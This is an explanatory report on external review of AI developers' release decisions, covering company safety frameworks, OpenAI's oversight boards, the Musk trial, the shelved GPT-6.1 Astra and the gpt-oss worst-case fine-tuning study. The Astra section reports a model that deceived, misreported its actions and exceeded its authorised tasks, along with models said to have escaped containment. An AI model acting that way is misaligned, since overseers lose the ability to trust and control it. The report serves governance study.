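# External review of AI developers' decisions to release or transfer models

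## Release decisions and who can review them

A release decision is an AI developer's choice to make a model available, including to whom, in what form and with which safeguards. This includes opening a model to the public, licensing it to another company or handing it to a government. Release carries a risk of misuse because the abilities that make a model useful can also help people cause harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. To reduce this risk, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers) and monitor how customers use the service. The developer's own executives usually then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In an external review, people not employed by the developer examine this judgment or the evidence behind it.

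At first, outsiders had no say in release decisions. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. OpenAI alone decided when to release progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

### Forms of release and what a developer can undo

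Staged release made sense for GPT-2 because OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot get them back. Other forms of release are easier to reverse.

Under trusted access, a developer gives a model only to selected organisations, often with fewer safeguards than a public release would have. The developer knows who the users are and can cut any of them off. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, treats small private deployments as potentially much less risky than large public ones. When there are fewer safeguards, safety depends more on which organisations the developer picks and how well they protect their access.

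When a developer offers a model as a public service, anyone who signs up can use it through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can tighten a classifier overnight, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. It can also repair the model's defences after someone discovers a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past them, but it cannot take back the answers users have already received.

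When a developer licenses a model to another company, the contract and the location of the weights determine what the developer can reverse. If the partner sends its requests to the developer's servers, the arrangement resembles a public service with one very large customer. If the partner holds its own copy, the developer may need the partner's consent, or a court, to stop its use. A reviewer who looks only at the model will miss these differences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses the problem internally by having the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, review major contracts such as deployment partnerships for consistency with it.

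Google DeepMind warns that publishing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards that the developer trained into the model or deployed with it. A safer version released later helps only those who choose to switch to it. External review can therefore prevent harm from an open-weights release only if it takes place before the release.

### From capability tests to an executive's decision

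Developers use different terms but follow much the same steps before a release. Google DeepMind starts with capability tests, which measure what a model without safeguards could help an attacker do. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time, because a determined attacker would do the same, and compare the results with a "critical capability level", the point at which the model could contribute to severe harm. The company also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

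In the spring of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google disclosed this, said that revisions might reach the critical level within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

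If a model reaches a critical level, the developer tests its safeguards. Automated tests measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, and red teams (people who play the attacker) look for jailbreaks. Staff then write up the remaining risk. At this point, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model poses an acceptable risk. The argument has to cover questions that tests can't settle, such as how many people are likely to attempt misuse and what would happen if the safeguards failed.

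The file then goes to an internal group, which makes a recommendation, and to executives, who decide whether to release the model. Monitoring after release may reopen that decision.

Developers make judgments well before that last step. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. It also decides whether an updated model differs enough from its predecessor to need a new assessment. An outsider who sees only completed assessments does not learn which ones the company thought unnecessary.

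### Who holds the last word

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the outcome. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it explained that the group might recommend approving a deployment, doing more tests or strengthening protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites passages in which OpenAI makes its top leaders responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risk, and allows them to decide without the group's participation. In a May 2026 document on its legal obligations, OpenAI confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

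At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans based on it. The officer therefore both approves deployments and enforces the policy that governs them. Stelling and colleagues, who read an earlier version of the policy, could not tell whether the role belonged with the people who take risks or the people who challenge them.

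Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework divides the process into three stages: planning, evaluating and mitigating, and deciding. Senior decision-makers take part through a centralised review. Under Amazon's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, testers report any model that exceeds a critical threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president of the team developing it. The senior vice-president has an obvious interest in releasing the model.

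Google DeepMind is the least specific of the five. It deploys a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after the "appropriate governance function", which it does not name, finds the residual risk acceptable. Version 2.0 of the framework named three internal councils. Google DeepMind removed the names in version 3.0. In version 3.1 (April 2026), it added a short section on governance but did not restore them.

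### Marginal risk and other room for discretion

Who decides matters more because the rules leave a good deal to judgment. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". It may accept a lower level of security around a dangerous model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. It is striking that this clause is so open-ended, since nobody can reverse such a release.

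Conditions tied to competitors leave still more room. They rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If anyone can already download a model that gives an attacker the same help, withholding a second one prevents little harm. But each release can raise the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose five companies hold similar models and the least careful of them releases first, with weak safeguards. Each of the other four can then argue, correctly, that its own release adds little. The public ends up with five poorly guarded models without anyone having judged the total risk acceptable.

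Companies build the comparison in at different points:

- Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, so a rival's equally capable model can keep Meta's below it.
- Google DeepMind measures capability against a world without generative AI, which makes the threshold itself hard to argue away. It brings competitors in afterwards: when it weighs the residual risk, it may count the fact that another public model is equally capable and less well protected.
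- OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported, would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit had been "medium risk".

Anthropic has moved in the same direction, but with more procedural requirements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic now commits to disclosing when it considers the absolute risk significant, even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve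 the risk report.

Anthropic also has competitor clauses that work in the opposite direction, committing it to delay development and deployment in some cases. It promises to do so if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant rivals can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. These promises cover only models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. They also depend on Anthropic's assessment of its rivals, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Outsiders can check a marginal-risk claim about models already on the market much more easily than a claim about what a competitor is about to release.

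### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much these documents bind the companies that wrote them. They scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The criteria are adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it contains nothing on the point and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

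Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Amazon 18%, which was also the median. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. The low scores alone are not very informative, because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. The gap between the median and 54% is more informative, because at least one developer has already made each of those stronger commitments in writing.

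The researchers found that most companies hedge their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider", and often promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now. They accept that this may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but it leaves outsiders with few specific commitments to hold a company to.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they make go or no-go decisions, but independent challenge to the people who run that process is much rarer. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee responsible for risk. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

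The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It scored documents, not conduct, so a company with good habits and a thin framework does badly. A company can also get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, despite having committed to share such results. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some scores are also out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions of their frameworks that the team assessed (2.2 and 3.0 respectively). Anthropic's current policy is better on interference than its score suggests, as it now states that external reviewers of its risk reports may publish anything except confidential information.

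### What outsiders can examine

"External review" can refer to quite different work, and a favourable result in one kind does not carry over to another.

| Object of review | Question | What reviewers need |
|---|---|---|
| The model | What can it do, and do its safeguards hold? | A version close to the planned release, sometimes with fewer safeguards |
| The developer's test methods | Do the tests measure the danger in question? | Test designs, scoring rules and statistical methods |
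| Compliance with the safety framework | Did the company follow its own procedure? | Internal records |
| The release decision | Does the evidence justify accepting the remaining risk? | The full risk argument, the limit on acceptable risk and the expected benefits |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the leading developers, who make up this industry body, use outsiders for much of the work of examining their models. Assessors may run their own tests or attack a model's safeguards as a criminal would. They may also rerun the developer's tests, which is most useful when a result falls just short of a threshold.

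A methodology review involves no new testing. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They can find a badly designed test this way, but not a mistake made while running it. The Forum's category of third-party assessment also includes the work of specialists who join a developer's team to supply missing expertise. Their work may well improve the tests, but it doesn't check the developer's conclusions.

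Compliance is the narrowest of the four. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The review expressly excludes whether the outcomes were good. A company can pass such a review and still release something dangerous that its framework does not cover. For example, the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

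A holistic review, as the Forum calls it, comes closest to reviewing the decision itself. Reviewers follow the argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough, looking for weak inferences such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. They still need to know how much risk is too much, but companies give them little guidance. Every developer in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Reviewers also can't simply borrow a standard from elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management standards for AI date from before general-purpose models and that scientific consensus on the newer systems is lacking.

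### Advice and the power to stop

A reviewer may examine all four without having any say in the decision. Most external review is advisory. The developer hears the advice, may publish it, and then decides. Someone can stop a release only if it cannot properly go ahead without their consent. Anthropic's board and trust have this power in the marginal-risk cases, but both are part of the company's own governance. Its external reviewers don't have this power. They receive a risk report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, after the chief executive has approved it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Their criticism can embarrass the company or shape its next decision, but it will often come too late to affect the current one. This delay matters a great deal when Anthropic cannot withdraw what it has released, though it matters little for a service that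 the company can withdraw.

The Forum holds that outside assessments complement rather than replace internal safety processes and corporate governance, partly because a developer's own staff know its systems best. Newman and colleagues point instead to food safety and pharmaceuticals, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of safety. They want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as test against them, and response plans that include refusing a release.

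Anthropic's stated position is closer to this view than its procedures suggest. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It has not offered to submit to such a body without other developers doing the same. Even a reviewer with a veto would have to decide how much to defer to the developer's judgment.

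## OpenAI's boards: the Microsoft licence and the power to halt a release

OpenAI has set up two bodies that could, on paper, stop its executives from releasing a model. It ran the Deployment Safety Board jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor and the main licensee of its models. The Safety and Security Committee consists of OpenAI directors. Neither is fully external, since Microsoft profits from OpenAI's releases and the directors are responsible for the company. Both depend on executives for information, and much of the public evidence about them comes from disputes over whether executives provided that information.

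### A joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft established the board's procedures in 2021. According to an account Microsoft prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and any model above a threshold had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in later products. Staff wrote up how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, drawing on adversarial tests and, "as appropriate", on outside evaluations. Microsoft then ran a separate review of each finished product, in which it could add safeguards such as content filters.

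OpenAI's own submission to the summit (OpenAI, 2023) described a stronger board, which had to approve any decision by OpenAI or Microsoft to deploy a model above the threshold. The board could in effect veto deployments by either company, but it had no say over which models OpenAI trained. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above the threshold.

Neither company named the board's members in these accounts, published the threshold or explained how the board reached a decision. In August 2024, three years after the board was created, US Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for basic facts about it. They asked what the threshold was, who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule them (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

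A joint board has one advantage over a purely internal one. Microsoft had its own technical staff and early access to the models, so it could question OpenAI's evidence as few outsiders could. But it also wanted to put the models into its products quickly. OpenAI stated in the same submission that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with Microsoft and nobody else. Microsoft could therefore deploy them on its own, so the requirement for board approval depended on both companies choosing to follow it.

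### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. The test included an early version of GPT-4, which the Deployment Safety Board had not yet approved. Warren and Trahan recount that Microsoft at first denied this and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pressed the company. A Microsoft spokesman then told The New York Times that the test had been small and that the board had approved it afterwards.

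Nobody has publicly linked the test to any harm. It matters because this was the first model the board was meant to review, and one of the two partners went ahead without waiting. Approval after the fact is also a weak safeguard, because board members are then judging something their own company has already done.

At the time, OpenAI's directors controlled the whole company through its nonprofit parent. Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, wrote in March 2025 that one of them learned of the test from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but did not mention the test. Hagey also reported that Altman told directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

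In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The India deployment was one of the warning signs behind that decision, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, including Toner and Tasha McCauley. The two later argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

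### What witnesses swore to in 2026

Until 2026, most of the evidence for this came from press reports and interviews with people who had lost a power struggle. That year, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. Several people who had dealt with the safety board testified under oath.

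The most specific evidence came from Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes a recorded deposition in which Murati testified that Altman had once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, previously the company's general counsel. Hagey had earlier reported that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that the company's top lawyer denied giving any such clearance.

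Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the broader claim that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). That is a sound principle, but Schizer was responding to facts that Molo asked him to assume. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misstated whether the model needed a review, but it does not establish that the model was released without one.

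McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Murati said he was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In her deposition, Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's live coverage of the trial for The Verge. If she was right, even a board that saw every model would have had to rely on weak tests.

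Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers presented the suit as an attempt to damage a competitor. They also drew concessions from the other side's witnesses. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Despite her complaints about Altman, Murati had wanted him to stay on as chief executive.

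An advisory jury found in OpenAI's favour, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But the claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and its shift towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled colleagues about safety reviews. Murati's statement remains the best evidence on that point because she worked closely with Altman, testified under penalty of perjury and had checked his claim at the time.

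### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

The Microsoft licence also created a very different kind of outside check. OpenAI's original agreements with Microsoft covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's stated goal, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control rather than an investor's.

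As the technology improved, the clause became a commercial problem. OpenAI's directors could cut their largest investor off from future models by declaring AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to dispute the declaration.

In October 2025 the two companies signed a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. When they announced the panel, they did not name its members or publish its method. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products, however, would now run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration of AGI could therefore no longer keep a powerful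 model from Microsoft, which had been its original function.

In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the verification process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to an overall cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement did not mention the panel, which has little left to decide now that the payments and the main licence are tied to fixed dates.

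The panel's task was to determine what a model could do, because money depended on the answer. Even at its strongest, it would not have reviewed release decisions in any useful sense. It could correctly find that a system fell short of AGI even if that system could already help someone attack a power grid. Still, the companies accepted in principle that neither should judge a technical question in which both had a financial stake. OpenAI's executives have a similar stake in whether a model is safe enough to sell.

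### The Safety and Security Committee

After Altman's return, OpenAI rebuilt its internal checks around its board. Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* describes a plan published in December 2023, under which executives would decide whether a model was safe enough to deploy and directors could reverse their decisions. This gave the directors real power, but they could use it only if they knew about a decision.

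In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI had just broken up the team responsible for controlling far more capable future systems, and that the new committee's leaders included Altman, the chief executive. Because Altman helped to lead the committee that reviewed his releases, it was not much of a check on him.

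OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. OpenAI called the committee independent. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until the company has resolved safety concerns.

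Independence here means independence from management. Every member also sat on OpenAI's board, which is responsible for the company's success as well as its safety. By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what users may post, shares no members with Meta's board of directors. However, directors are entitled to see company records and can dismiss a chief executive, which no outside panel can do. Campbell's objection in court was her concern that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

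Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the committee comes last, after leadership has accepted or rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Unless it asks for more, the committee sees a case that executives have already settled. The Safety Advisory Group later also took part in the decision to publish the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

### What Delaware and California require

The committee's powers were at first a matter of company policy, which the board could change. They became part of an agreement with two states in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. In October both agreed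 not to object, in return for a set of undertakings.

The for-profit company is now called OpenAI Group and its nonprofit parent the OpenAI Foundation. Under the undertakings:

- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation, with authority over safety and security across the whole enterprise. It can order safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
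- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of OpenAI Group, but can attend its meetings and receive the information its directors receive.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove those directors. Within a year, at least two of its own directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who do not serve on the company's board.

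The right to stop a model that has passed every threshold is the most valuable of these, because it lets the committee make its own decision instead of being bound by the judgments executives made in setting and applying the thresholds. The commitments are also harder to drop than a voluntary framework, since OpenAI made them to public officials who can take it to court.

The two boards are much less separate. When the new structure took effect in October 2025, Kolter was the only member of his committee who did not also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Molo told the jury in the Musk trial that the foundation was in charge of the company in name only, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported. He was arguing a client's case, and the foundation's legal powers are considerable. But people who have approved the company's commercial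 plans as members of one board will find it hard to overturn them as members of the other.

The undertakings also give neither attorney general a say over the release of a particular model, and they don't oblige the committee to publish its reasons. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential, and there is no public record of it using its powers.

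### Internal audit as a check on executives

The undertakings give the committee's chair a right to information but do not provide anyone to check that it is complete. Incomplete information was the old board's central complaint. Large companies in other industries use internal auditors for such checks. These employees or contractors examine whether the company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the executives they examine.

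*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things such auditors could examine at an AI developer. The first is the model itself, for instance by testing whether its classifiers block harmful answers. The second is the set of systems around the model, such as the security of the weights. The third is the company's governance, including its release gates (the approvals a model needs before launch), the routes by which staff raise concerns and the rules for overriding a decision. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, slow down releases and go out of date as people invent new jailbreaks. Audits of governance are cheaper and cause less delay, and their results stay valid for longer because a company's decision procedures change less often than its models.

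A governance audit would have suited the events of 2022 because the auditor would not have needed to know whether GPT-4 was dangerous. The auditor would only have needed to compare a list of live deployments with a list of the Deployment Safety Board's approvals and report any mismatch straight to the directors. That comparison would have revealed the India test and the two unapproved additions that Toner found, provided that the auditor could see Microsoft's deployments as well as OpenAI's.

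Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers obtain this kind of assurance today. Outside evaluators test particular capabilities and other firms certify security, but hardly anyone checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now pushes its signatories toward such checks by requiring them to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

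There are good reasons to doubt that internal audit could achieve much. Leading developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would typically review about three models after their release. Auditors may also struggle to stay independent in a young company dominated by its founder. Finally, an audit only informs the board. OpenAI's 2023 directors eventually learned what they had not been told, but most of them lost their seats when they acted on it.

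### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. The decision is the clearest known case of OpenAI withholding a finished model on safety grounds, so it is the best available test of how the company's structure works in practice.

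The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, which found that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that the model tried to use external tools even where this could create safety risks. In other respects, Astra was better than its predecessor and less inclined to give up on hard tasks.

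These faults are serious in a model meant to work with little supervision, but they mostly concern what it might do on its own, not how criminals might misuse it. OpenAI's published rules are less developed for this kind of risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, sorts models into tiers by capability. One set of tiers covers loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive and to act without authorisation. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the parts about AI that improves itself. The tiers set no rate of false reporting above which OpenAI would hold a model back.

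OpenAI's explanation came from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, who told the Journal that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. This suggests that somebody weighed Astra's faults against its usefulness, though OpenAI did not reveal who. OpenAI's procedures gave the decision to leadership, with oversight by the Safety and Security Committee. Reports by Rai and NDTV Profit, and The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (2026), attribute the choice simply to OpenAI and mention no vote or order by the committee.

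They do not mention an outside reviewer either. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on outside experts "as available and appropriate". That promise applies to models it deploys, so OpenAI need not record why it withheld one. It announced its first agreements with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, only in November.

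Defenders of executive discretion can fairly cite this case. OpenAI gave up a flagship launch the day before its annual developer conference after its tests found a problem, though no regulator forced it to. This is hard to reconcile with the view, common among OpenAI's critics since 2023, that the company releases whatever it has ready.

Critics can argue that OpenAI showed restraint under pressure. According to The Free Press Journal, two OpenAI models had escaped containment since July and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, and another had gained access to a database of Australia's health system. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had said it would pause some of its training, and Altman had just backed a call for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model known to overstep its instructions would have been commercially reckless that month, whatever the company's principles,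 so its restraint is weaker evidence of what it would do in a quieter year with a competitor about to launch.

The case also did not test the committee's power to halt a release, which matters when executives want to go ahead and the committee does not. Nothing in the public record suggests that they disagreed about Astra. Outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was. Jain disclosed that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not name them. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore look for the same tests in the results it publishes for later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

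## gpt-oss: outside experts review a plan to publish model weights

OpenAI named no outside reviewers when it shelved Astra, but a year earlier it had invited three to examine its evidence for a release it could not undo. On August 5, 2025, it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. The larger model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial reasoning models at the time, and could run on a single high-end processor. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop has.

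OpenAI had planned to publish the weights in July. Gizmodo reported that Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests, writing that once weights are out "they can't be pulled back". Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images of children, and copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that attackers could retrain the gpt-oss models to cause harm.

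### Playing the attacker

Developers of earlier open models often estimated the danger by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. They object that refusal rates describe the model as released, while a determined attacker will modify it before using it.

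Meta learned early that a developer has little control over weights once it shares them. It offered the first Llama model in February 2023 only to researchers it approved, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. Meta's own leaders made these decisions, and they still make such decisions today.

Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost no requests, with little loss of ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, using the same system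 OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. OpenAI has not released either version.

The team assessed absolute risk by asking whether an attacker could push gpt-oss to "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get without it, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so the team used o3 as a reference point. To assess marginal risk, they compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

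### What the tests found

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. Its main weakness was in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it stayed below human experts even after extra training on that skill. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3.

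Retraining barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and more practice at hacking did not fix these problems.

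The comparison with open models was less clear-cut. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of them in biology, and it beat DeepSeek R1 by roughly three to five points on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI's researchers wrote that some existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss on most biology tests, but they were comparing the released version, without web search, and an attacker would more likely use the retrained one. But the team had not retrained the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

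The researchers also acknowledged that they might have underestimated what the model could do. Their training data were limited, they gave the model fairly simple tools, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Someone might also restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

That filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after download. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers expected o4-mini, which was trained without this cut, to do better on biology than gpt-oss, but the two performed similarly. They took this as a sign that an attacker would gain little by restoring the data, though it also suggests that the filtering had achieved little.

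OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

### What the reviewers received

The three outside reviewers were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR later published its own account. OpenAI first gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. They could also question the researchers in a one-hour session. The results in the draft came from a retrained o4-mini, because OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss only after receiving the reviewers' recommendations.

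SecureBio also tested gpt-oss itself, while METR only reviewed the methodology. OpenAI defends the choice of a methodology review in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), saying that few organisations outside the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise to retrain a large model for the worst case. Asking each reviewer to repeat the work would have been wasteful and perhaps impossible. This is a reasonable argument for reviewing the method, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI made the scope so narrow.

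Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation was in scope only if it met three conditions. It had to improve how OpenAI drew out dangerous capabilities or add a test, it had to relate to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. In an earlier version, OpenAI had also invited suggestions for safeguards.
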